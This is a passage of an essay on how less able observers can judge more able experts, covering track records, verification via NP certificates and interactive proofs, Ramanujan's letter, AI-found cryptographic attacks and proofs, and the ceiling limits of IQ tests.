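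Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. He argues that a novice who can't assess an expert's present claims may still be able to assess her past ones, because the same claim can be *esoteric* (out of a novice's reach) from one position and *exoteric* (within reach) from another. A prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 is esoteric for ordinary people until the day itself, when anyone there can check it. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some method they lack, even if they have no idea what it is. They can make the same inference about someone who correctly says what will make a broken car start.

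Lucky guesses are less of a concern when there are many possible answers. Goldman notes that a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. If only one in 10,000 would cure the patient, picking it scores about 13 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, compared with one bit for correctly answering an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Few experts have a record that a novice can inspect, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look one up. Goldman suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for the rest, because they train students and assess colleagues. This resembles the chain of players between the club player and Omar, except that most links in Goldman's chain are opinions rather than sets of results.

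### Luck, borrowed answers and early reputations

Suppose that 1,024 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all ten right. An observer who hears only about that person sees a record that any one guesser had a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving. The club player has the same chance of losing ten decisive games in a row to an equal, but he did not pick his opponent out of a thousand people for having beaten him.

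If the crowd also contains one forecaster who is always right, the observer should expect about two perfect records and cannot tell skill from luck. Ten more predictions will almost certainly show which forecaster is skilled, as long as the observer chooses whom to watch before the new results come in. Collecting ten more results is easy for weather forecasts but very slow for predictions about wars.

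A good record may also rest on somebody else's ability. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician. Max takes every question he is asked to Andrew, so nearly all his answers are right. Grundmann concludes that expertise requires being able to reason from the evidence oneself. If "more capable" just means reaching correct answers more often, Max is more capable than most people as long as Andrew keeps helping him. A list of correct answers can't show whether Max had help, so an observer who wants to know what he can do without Andrew has to make sure that he works alone.

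Huang raises a subtler problem in *Track Records* by simulating a community of scientists who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their estimate, some more accurately than others. The program correctly scores how well each scientist has predicted the tosses so far, and everyone can see the scores. A scientist who gave heads a 30 per cent chance, for example, gets 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads. The scientists regard those with the best average scores as the experts.

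Huang compares two versions of the model over 100 rounds, averaging the results of 600 runs. In the first, the scientists rank each other but form their estimates alone, and recognition tracks accuracy more and more closely. In the second, they also move their own estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records. Their estimates then become less accurate on average, and recognition becomes a much poorer guide to who is accurate.

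The trouble starts in the early rounds, when some scientists have good records by luck. Others adopt their views, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. Their track records are then of little use for telling them apart. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and two scientists estimate the probability at 0.70 and 0.72. It would take more than 8,000 tosses for the first scientist's record to be better by two standard deviations. If the second scientist had said 0.50, it would take fewer than 100.

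When Huang made the scientists wait 50 rounds before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly once they started listening. Having half of them choose their advisers at random helped only modestly. Huang suggests that something similar may have happened in psychology, where early findings on priming, the effect of subtle cues on later behaviour, shaped a lot of research before other researchers failed to replicate them.

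These results count against Goldman's hope that experts with proven records can vouch for the rest, since the vouching changes what everyone believes. They are less of a problem for an observer outside the group who only tracks who is right. Huang also notes that once the scientists nearly agree, picking out the most accurate one brings little benefit. The model is mainly about ranking peers, and it does not cover the case where one target is far more accurate than the observer and nobody has copied anyone.

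### Cognitive islands

Grundmann argues that track records work well as evidence of ability only in a few predictive sciences, such as astrophysics and chemistry. He excludes history, politics, mathematics, philosophy and biology. Excluding biology seems too strict, since Goldman's examples include treatments for sick patients. Grundmann adds that even in the predictive sciences, scientists confirm many predictions in laboratories, and a novice could not read the results. Levy observes that where a record is public and easy to read, people have usually consulted it already and the dispute has ended. The disputes that last, where novices most need help, are therefore mostly those in which the record itself is in question.

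*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) describes the extreme case, a *cognitive island*, which is a field where only experts can evaluate other experts. A field is an island only if novices have no test for expertise in it and it has no link to another field where they do have one. Many obscure subjects have such links. Few people can assess a theory of metal fatigue, but engineers rely on it to build aircraft, and anyone can see whether the wings break off. Morality and art are more plausible islands. If two critics disagree about whether a novel is great, no later event will show a novice which of them was right.

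On an island, an observer has no results to judge by, so the worry that only an equal can judge applies in full. Nguyen does not think that novices there are entirely helpless, but he argues that they are vulnerable to what he calls a *runaway echo chamber*. A novice with poor judgement picks a poor adviser, learns from him what good judgement looks like, and uses that lesson to choose the next adviser. A reader with a bad guide to novels may be satisfied with it for life, because no losses reveal the mistake as they would to a gambler following bad tips.

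## The view that checking an answer is easier than finding it

In *The Principles of Science* (1874), the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons asked which two numbers multiply to make 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can confirm this in a few minutes, but finding the two numbers by hand is much harder. Someone who tried the primes in order would need more than 8,600 divisions to reach 89,681, which would take over 700 hours at five minutes each.

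When checking an answer is this much easier than finding it, an observer can set a problem that he cannot solve and check the reply himself. He does not have to share the target's ability, which Plato's Socrates thought necessary, or wait to see whether a patient recovers.

An observer who chooses the problem can sometimes start from the answer. Jevons knew the factors because he had chosen them and multiplied them, which took no special ability. Suppose Ines wants to test two people who say they can factor large numbers. She picks two long primes, multiplies them and hands over only the product, so she knows the answer to a problem she could not have solved. She can make the next problem harder by using longer primes. If one person gives up at 100 digits and the other at 150, she has ranked two people who are far better at factoring than she is. The club player could not rank Ruth and Omar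 this way, because he could test them only by playing against them himself.

### Problems with short certificates

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". For example, "Does this number have a factor between 1 and 90,000?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate.

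Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains any other problems, so it remains possible that finding an answer is never much harder than checking it. According to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check. They disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. In June, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) predicted that neither people nor machines would settle the question in its author's lifetime. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

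Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, which three researchers in Kanpur showed to be in P in 2002. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a proof in October 2026 that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve the hardest cases of certain NP problems grows. Refuting it would not show that P equals NP, but it would mean that the gap between finding and checking is smaller than many researchers had assumed.

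An observer only needs a particular problem that he can check and could not have solved. He does not need to know whether P equals NP, which concerns the worst cases as problems grow without limit. If someone discovered a fast method for factoring, the observer could still check every answer, but the answers would be weaker evidence of ability because anyone with the method could produce them.

A certificate that proves a "yes" answer may also be no help in proving a "no". Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map could add up its length, but this did not show that no shorter route existed. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. They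 proved that it was the shortest in May 2004, using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine. An observer in 2003 could see that Helsgaun had found a very good route, but not that he had found the best.

### The secret coin

An observer can check some claims by asking questions, even when no short certificate for them is known. The standard example concerns *graphs*, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if they differ only in the names of their points. A list matching the old names to the new ones certifies that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every pair that is not. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the fastest method with a proven bound for all graphs, but its running time could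 still grow faster than any fixed power of the number of points.

Tomas tells Ines that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. A is a ring of six points, and B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two lines. Ines could tell graphs this small apart by eye, but the same test works for graphs with thousands of points, where she could not. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised it in the 1980s:

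1. Ines tosses a coin to choose A or B, and keeps the result secret.
2. She renames the points of that graph at random and lists its lines under the new names.
3. She gives Tomas the list and asks which graph it came from.
4. She compares his reply with her coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the list matches only one of them, and Tomas can always give the right reply if he is able enough. If they are isomorphic, the list is equally likely to have come from either, so he will be right half the time, however intelligent he is. His chance of getting twenty replies right is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

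Ines can mark the replies because she made the list and remembers which graph her coin chose, though she could not work this out from the list itself. Mahran's theory of partitions does not rule this out, since it covers only observers whose verdict depends only on how they perceive the input, and Ines's verdict also depends on the coin. In any case, she is limited by computation rather than perception, since she can read every line on the list but cannot do the computation.

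The same method works for the blind observer in Schopenhauer's comparison. He takes a red card and a green card with different Braille marks on the back, holds one up at random with the mark hidden, and asks a friend which it is. After twenty correct replies, he has excellent evidence that his friend perceives a difference he cannot.

Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that an observer can check the same claims even if she tosses her coins in public, though the method is more complicated. After an adjustment for symmetrical graphs, the collection of renamed copies of A and B is twice as large if the graphs are different as it is if they are the same. Tomas can demonstrate the collection's size by finding members that meet conditions Ines draws at random.

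Twenty correct replies show that the graphs are different and that Tomas can tell them apart, but not that doing so is difficult. He may be looking for triangles, which Ines could learn to do in a minute. If he gets only half right, either the graphs are isomorphic or he cannot distinguish them, and Ines cannot tell which.

### Catching a false count

An *interactive proof* is a procedure in which an observer with limited computing power tests a claim by questioning a target that may be dishonest. A capable target can convince her if the claim is true, but no target has more than a small chance of convincing her if it is false. The class IP contains every yes-or-no problem for which such a procedure exists. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's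 length.

PSPACE contains all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, much more. It includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in many board games, if the board can be any size and the number of moves has a reasonable limit. A written certificate of a forced win would have to give a reply to every possible defence, so it could be far too long to read. Shamir's theorem means a weak player could still become convinced of the answer by questioning a much stronger one.

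The main technique comes from earlier work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Suppose a lamp lights if at least one of two switches, x and y, is on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, x + y − xy equals 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is not. Three of the four switch settings light the lamp, but Tomas claims that all four do.

Ines first asks Tomas for a formula for the number of lit settings at each value of x. The true formula is x + 1, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to three. Tomas needs them to add up to four, so he offers 2x + 1. Ines then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for x. A switch has no setting 7, but both formulas can still be calculated there. The true formula gives 8 and Tomas's gives 15.

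Ines now asks Tomas for a formula in y, with x fixed at 7, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. The true formula is 7 − 6y, whose values add up to 8, so Tomas has to make up another, such as 7 + y. Ines picks 20 for y. She can now work out the original formula herself, and gets 7 + 20 − 140 = −113. Tomas's formula gives 27, so she knows he was wrong.

All these formulas describe straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once. In each round, a false formula can match the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers Ines might pick, so Tomas's chance of escaping detection over the two rounds is at most 2 in 101. Ines could have tried every setting of two switches, but 100 switches have more than 10³⁰ settings. She could still check Tomas's answer in 100 rounds, with formulas that describe curves instead of straight lines and a larger range of numbers to pick from.

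IP = PSPACE also means that an observer of this kind who questions a single target can't verify answers to problems outside PSPACE, however capable the target is. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that she can go further by questioning two targets who cannot confer, and researchers have proposed debates between AI systems for related reasons. All of this applies only to questions with an exact mathematical form. A surgeon, for example, can't express a diagnosis as a polynomial, and even if she could, she might not be able to work out its value at a number the observer chose.

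### Consulting a stranger without a shared language

Ines and Tomas understand each other, even if she does not trust him. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) consider two parties who have no common language. Alice, an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power, sends radio messages to Bob, a person with limited computing power. Bob wants her help with a yes-or-no problem that he cannot solve.

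Bob can learn from Alice only if she is helpful in some sense. Juba and Sudan call her helpful if some efficient way of talking to her would give the right answer with probability at least two thirds, whatever anyone has said to her before. They prove that, for the hardest problems in PSPACE, a single strategy lets Bob get the answer from every helpful Alice, even though he does not know which way of talking to her works.

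Bob tries one *interpreter* after another, each a program that translates between his questions and Alice's messages. With each, he uses the translated Alice as the prover in an interactive proof. If she proves that the answer is yes, or that it is no, he accepts it. If the proof fails, he has the wrong interpreter or the wrong answer, and he tries again. An unhelpful Alice may waste his time but is unlikely to convince him of a wrong answer.

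No strategy lets Bob solve a problem outside PSPACE with every helpful Alice. In *Universal Semantic Communication*, Sudan (2009) outlines a proof using an Alice who always gives the replies that will end the conversation soonest. A computer can simulate these conversations within PSPACE, so if Bob always reached the right answer, the problem would be in PSPACE. Bob can therefore get answers to problems in PSPACE but no others, the same limit Ines faces because she distrusts Tomas.

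The search can also be extremely slow. The time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the shortest interpreter that works, and Juba and Sudan prove that this is unavoidable under a standard assumption. A computer could quickly try all of the roughly one million 20-bit interpreters, but trying all of the roughly 10¹⁵ 50-bit interpreters would take about 36 years at a million a second. An interpreter of 125 characters has about 1,000 bits, which is far too long for the search to be practical.

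Bob may get the right answers without learning what Alice means. If she uses "left" for "right" and "clockwise" for "anticlockwise" throughout, a conversation may make perfect sense to both of them. Bob learns very little from a failed search, because an Alice he cannot interpret looks the same as one who sends random noise, so he can detect a more capable mind but can't rule one out. Sudan's own objections to the work include that trying every interpreter is too slow and that people rarely communicate in order to compute. Juba, Sudan and Oded Goldreich later extended the result to other goals, but only where the weaker party can sense whether it is making progress.

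### Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree. Ramanujan's letters to him stated about 120 results, almost all without proof. Hardy described his reaction in a lecture, *The Indian Mathematician Ramanujan* (1937). He recognised some of the formulas as known. He managed to prove two others, both integrals, though with more trouble than he had expected. A group of formulas about continued fractions defeated him completely. One of them was

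1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2) × e^(2π/5)

Hardy decided that such formulas must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false.

Anyone with a calculator can carry out an easier test, which is to work out both sides of the formula. Both come to 0.998136045. This does not prove the formula, because the two sides might differ at the twentieth decimal place, but a crank would hardly get nine digits right by accident. The test requires almost none of Hardy's ability, though only someone who knows the subject could say how remarkable the formula is.

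Hardy was judging Ramanujan more than the individual formulas. For that he needed only some results that were true, hard to find and not copied, and the ones he had proved met those conditions. It is riskier to infer from them that the rest were true. Suppose that 12 of the 120 results had been false and Hardy had checked 20 at random. He would have had about a one in ten chance of finding no errors. In fact he checked the results he could prove rather than a random sample, and Ramanujan may also have been more likely to be right about those.

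Some of the results were false. Ramanujan thought he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with an error that would stay small however large the number became. Hardy later explained that the theory behind it would have been right only if the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes, had no complex zeros, but it has infinitely many. The formula is very accurate for small numbers, so a spot check with a table of primes would have supported it.

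Checking also requires someone to make the effort. The novelist C. P. Snow, a friend of Hardy's, wrote that two other leading mathematicians had already returned Ramanujan's work without comment. According to the mathematician Paul Erdős, Hardy once informally scored mathematicians for natural talent, giving himself 25, his colleague J. E. Littlewood 30, David Hilbert 80 and Ramanujan 100. The order may well be right, but nobody could prove that the gap between Hilbert and Ramanujan was four times the gap between Littlewood and Hardy.

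### The attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK was a candidate for a United States standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

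The attack runs from start to finish, so it is fairly easy to check. Someone can generate a random key, keep it secret and see whether the attack recovers it. Anthropic describes this test for another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of the LEA cipher. The secret key serves the same purpose as Ines's coin, except that nobody could plausibly guess it. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

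The same model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. It requires the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it, and people had to check the argument by reading it. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

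In this case checking took longer than finding, though the researchers were not cryptographers and specialists might have been quicker. The comparison doesn't contradict anything about P and NP, which concern the work one computer would need for each task. But an observer who has to rely on a more capable target is usually in the researchers' position, so it doesn't help him much that checking would be easier *for the target*.

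The HAWK result is strong evidence of ability in cryptanalysis, because the researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in that branch and mostly gave advice on managing the project. It is harder to say how often the model succeeds, because Anthropic published the strongest attacks it had found, and a list of successes leaves out failed attempts. Failures can also mislead. At first the model would not seriously try to improve the attack on AES because it judged this impossible, and an observer who stopped there would have concluded that it could not do the task.

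### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function is zero. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and that no one could check it by hand. The next day, the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that the proof was correct.

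A proof in Lean spells out every step in enough detail for a program to check, using fixed rules, whether it follows from the earlier ones. The program does not need to find the next step or understand its purpose. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a proof that several independently written checkers accepted, and points out that it could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs.

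Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. If someone had mistakenly defined the zeta function to have no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true of it, and the checkers would accept a worthless proof. The proof is long, but the statement people have to check is short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal version for Mathlib before there was a proof, so they could not have fitted it to one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib.

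The proof is a clear counterexample to the view that only an equal can judge. According to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, nobody yet fully understands it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". The proof was quick to check because of its form. By contrast, Alessandro Maria Masullo's rival proof, written without AI, is a 900-page draft in ordinary mathematical prose, and mathematicians are still working through it.

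A correct proof does not show whose ability produced it. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work, and Claude supplied key steps. The checkers would have given the same verdict if either had done all the work, just as Max's correct answers gave no sign that they came from Andrew. Observers have to rely on Alpöge's account of who did what.

Checking a proof also does not show how hard it was to find. The evidence for that comes from results: mathematicians tried and failed for 167 years. This is good evidence here, but a problem can also stay open because few people seriously tried the right approach. In October 2026 OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, found in that proof many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. He called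 the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking", which ranks the two achievements but does not measure the difference between them.

When two systems prove the same theorem, their proofs do little to show which is more capable. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of the claim that P ≠ NP. Both released versions in Lean, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložili důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's passed three independent checkers. An observer who knows only that both proofs are valid has no reason to rank one system above the other. To do that, the observer would need problems that only one of them can solve.

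### Answers with no short check

Mathematics is unusually favourable to this view, because a formal proof contains everything needed to check it. Mathematical ability may therefore be a poor guide to ability elsewhere. *Understanding AI* suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same systems might struggle to plan a wedding.

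Only part of the quality of a wedding seating plan is easy to check. If the couple write down who must sit together, who must sit apart and how many chairs each table has, anyone can check whether a plan obeys those rules. A planner who satisfies fifty rules that the couple could not satisfy themselves has shown some skill. But the couple also want the guests to enjoy themselves, and they can't check that by reading the plan. They may find out at the wedding, but they won't learn whether another plan would have been better, since they will hold the wedding only once.

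Much professional advice can be checked only in part. An engineer who says that a bridge has no dangerous flaw can show her calculations, but confirming the arithmetic does not confirm that she considered every way the bridge might fail. If she does name a flaw, a reader may be able to go and look at it. The part of her work that he can check can show that she knows more than he does without showing him whether the bridge is safe.

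## The view that a test can measure it, and the ceiling problem

An engineer's judgement of a bridge is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Psychologists who design mental tests avoid this difficulty by asking only questions whose answers they already know. They give many people the same questions, mark the replies against an answer key and compare the scores.

Suppose Grace, a recruiter, gives two applicants a reasoning test with 40 questions. She once took it herself and got 15 right. One applicant gets 24 right and the other gets 33. Grace could not have answered most of the questions, but marking takes her five minutes, and the scores give her good evidence that both applicants are better than she is at questions of this kind. They also give her some evidence that the second applicant is better than the first.

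Grace's result concerns 40 particular questions, but she wants to know about ability more generally. Boring meant "what the tests test" as a starting point for finding this out. If people who do well on a test also tend to do well at something else, their scores are evidence about that too. He thought that no test could measure intelligence alone, because every question also calls for some special ability, such as arithmetic or a grasp of verbal relations. Test designers therefore combine many kinds of question, so that each person's special strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel out. As evidence, Boring pointed out that two whole tests usually agree with each other more closely than the parts of one test do. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because whole tests are longer than their parts and so also average out more luck.

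A tester can use this method even if they would do badly on the test themselves. But they need a correct answer key, questions of suitable difficulty and enough people to compare the target with, and all of these are harder to get as the target's ability rises.

### Writing questions for abler people

An author can build a problem from its solution, as Ines did when she multiplied two primes. Chris Cole's *How to Protect High-Range Tests* describes how this could work for reasoning questions. Cole writes for the Mega Society, a club that aims to admit only people with one-in-a-million scores. One question on its former entrance test shows three positions from an unfamiliar board game and asks for the fourth. The solver has to realise that the pictures show a game and that both sides are playing as well as possible, and then work out the rules. An author who starts with the rules can use a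 computer to find the best play, then print three of the positions and keep the fourth as the answer. The author can make a new question by changing the board or the pieces.

Working backwards guarantees an answer, but not a unique one. A clever solver may find different rules that fit the first three positions equally well but give a different fourth.

A test's author can also take more time than the solver. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) reprints some questions about ants from the Titan Test, a very hard test with no time limit. An ant sits at each corner of a solid, and each ant picks an edge at random and walks along it to the next corner. The question is how likely it is that no two ants meet. On a tetrahedron, each of the four ants has three edges to choose from, so they can move in 3⁴ = 81 ways. The author can write out all 81 in an evening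 and find that the ants avoid each other in six, so the answer is 6/81, or 2/27. On an icosahedron, which has 12 corners and five edges at each, there are about 244 million ways, but a computer can check them all the same way. Test-takers aren't allowed to use a computer, so they need an insight that the author didn't need.

A group can write questions that none of its members could write alone, since each member knows different things and can check the others' questions for faults. Cole says that the College Board, which runs the SAT, can afford hundreds of question writers and thousands of people to try out the questions. But the members of a group can still make the same mistake, as happened with the 1982 question about the rolling circle.

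Finally, an author can ask about something that has not happened yet, such as which of 50 companies will go bankrupt within two years. Anyone can write such a question and mark the answers once the two years are over. Nobody can steal the answer key before then, because it doesn't exist. The drawbacks are that the author has to wait for the results and that luck affects them, as it does any record of predictions.

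Some questions have no such independent check. In *Tempting the Medicine Freaks* (1985), the journalist David Owen observes that only the grading of the SAT is objective, because people write the questions and choose the answers, and the format leaves no room for a second correct one. Two questions on the Mega Test, the society's former entrance test, asked which pattern did not belong. Cole (1992), in *Guest Editorial*, reports that a test-taker who had lost marks on both posted them on the internet and received more than 100 replies, which split into two camps. Solvers can check how often the ants meet by counting, but the odd pattern depends only on what the author intended, so a solver who finds a better reason for a different answer is marked wrong.

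### Mental age and rarity

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon created the first intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. Later testers expressed a child's result as a *ratio IQ*:

ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

A child's mental age is the age at which the average child does equally well. A six-year-old who does as well as the average nine-year-old therefore has a ratio IQ of 150.

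The ratio makes no sense for adults. Boring reported that average performance stops improving at about fourteen, so an average forty-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 35. The ratio also fails for very able children. An eight-year-old needs a mental age of 14.4 to have an IQ of 180, but if average performance stops improving at fourteen, no age group has an average that high. Testers can give such a child a score only by adopting some convention for mental ages beyond the limit.

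Modern tests use a *deviation IQ*, which compares people with others of their own age. The publisher first gives the test to a *norm sample*, a group chosen to represent the population. A person's rank in their age group then determines their place on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15. With that standard deviation, someone z standard deviations above average has an IQ of 100 + 15z.

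The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) had a norm sample of 2,200 children (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019, *Extended Norms*). The normal curve implies that very few of them had exceptionally high ability.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this level | Expected number among 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
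| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.07 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0006 |

The chance that the sample contained a child with an IQ of 160 or above was about 7 per cent. To expect ten such children, the publisher would have had to test about 316,000. The test covers ages 6 to 16, so each child is compared with only about 200 children of the same age. The highest IQ among 200 children will be about 141 on average. The publisher produces scores much higher than this by extending the curve beyond the children it tested, on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape.

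The number also depends on the scale. The Cattell test has a standard deviation of 24, while older versions of the Stanford-Binet, the American revision of Binet's test, used 16. Redvaldsen's figures imply that a Cattell IQ of 153 is about as rare as a Stanford-Binet IQ of 135.

On any of these scales, a deviation IQ expresses how rare a performance is. It ranks people, but does not measure how much better one reasons than another. If everyone in the top 1 per cent became much better at reasoning but stayed in the same order, their IQs would be the same as before once the publisher had updated the norms. Like the top boy in Spearman's school, a target who outscored the whole sample could rank no higher than first, however far ahead they were.

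### What ten questions can show

*Item response theory* is a way of estimating ability that treats each question separately. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The person's ability is θ (theta), measured here in standard deviations above average, so θ = 2 corresponds to an IQ of 130 and θ = 4 to 160. The question's difficulty is b, the ability at which someone has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around b.

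How much a question helps to locate someone's ability is its *information*:

information = a²P(1 − P)

A question gives the most information when P, the probability of a correct answer, is one half. If Grace is already sure that an applicant will get a question right, she learns almost nothing by asking it. The information from different questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

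Suppose a test has ten questions, each with a = 1.5 and b = 2. For someone at θ = 2, each question gives 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625 units of information. The ten together give 5.625, so the standard error is 0.42, or about 6 IQ points. Someone at θ = 4 has a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, so the total information falls to about 1.02 and the standard error rises to 0.99, or 15 IQ points.

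| θ | IQ | Expected number right | Standard error in IQ points | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 5.0 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 145 | 8.2 | 8 | 13% |
| 4 | 160 | 9.5 | 15 | 62% |
| 5 | 175 | 9.9 | 30 | 90% |

The usual way to estimate ability is to choose the value of θ that makes the person's answers most likely. For these questions, that is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Eight right answers give an estimate of 2.92, an IQ of 144, and nine give 3.46, an IQ of 152. Ten give no finite estimate. The last column keeps rising towards 100 per cent as ability increases but never reaches it, so a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely.

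EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, therefore leaves out candidates who get everything right or everything wrong when it estimates ability on one of its screening tests. Designers of AI benchmarks face the same limit when the best systems score close to the maximum.

A tester can get a finite IQ estimate from a perfect score by also considering how rare high ability is. If abilities follow the normal curve, the most probable IQ is about 144 for someone who answers all ten questions correctly and about 140 for someone who answers nine correctly. But the 144 depends on the population and the questions, and everyone with a perfect score gets the same estimate. Two people with true IQs of 160 and 190 would probably both get perfect scores.

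Harder questions solve the problem in theory. Ten questions with b = 4 would measure someone at 160 as precisely as the original ten measure someone at 130. In an adaptive test, for which de Ayala gives an algorithm, each question depends on the earlier answers, so an able person soon reaches the hard ones. This saves time, but somebody still has to write the hard questions and find out how hard they are.

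Finding out is difficult with a sample of ordinary size. Suppose the publisher tries one question with a = 1.5 and b = 4 on 2,200 people. If the model is right, about 16 will answer it correctly, with an average IQ of only about 121. The average is that low because people at that level, though each is unlikely to succeed, far outnumber people at 160. The publisher has to estimate the question's difficulty from people it was not written for, and trust that the formula holds at abilities nobody in the sample had.

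### Children above 180

The American psychologist Leta Hollingworth described twelve children who scored above 180 on the Stanford-Binet. These were ratio IQs, which are less rare than the same scores on the modern deviation scale. Raiford and colleagues expect one child in 20 million to have a deviation IQ of 180 or more. At that rate, Hollingworth would have needed about 240 million children to find twelve, when the population of the United States was about 130 million.

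A five-year-old who does as well as the average nine-year-old has a ratio IQ of 180. This is remarkable, but there is no particular reason to think it happens only once in 20 million children. The same four-year lead at age ten gives a ratio IQ of 140. Hollingworth's scores are good evidence that the children were far ahead of their age, but they don't reliably predict exactly how far ahead the children would stay.

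Gross notes that Hollingworth followed her subjects from childhood into adulthood, which is the right way to find out whether the scores predicted anything outside the test. But twelve people are too few to show much, and without a comparison group of children who scored 150, their later careers cannot show whether a child who scores 180 has better prospects than one who scores 150. The answer key was also less secure than a modern one, because the psychologist Lewis Terman had published a complete guide to the Stanford-Binet in 1916, which a determined parent could have used to coach a child.

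### Giving children a test for older students

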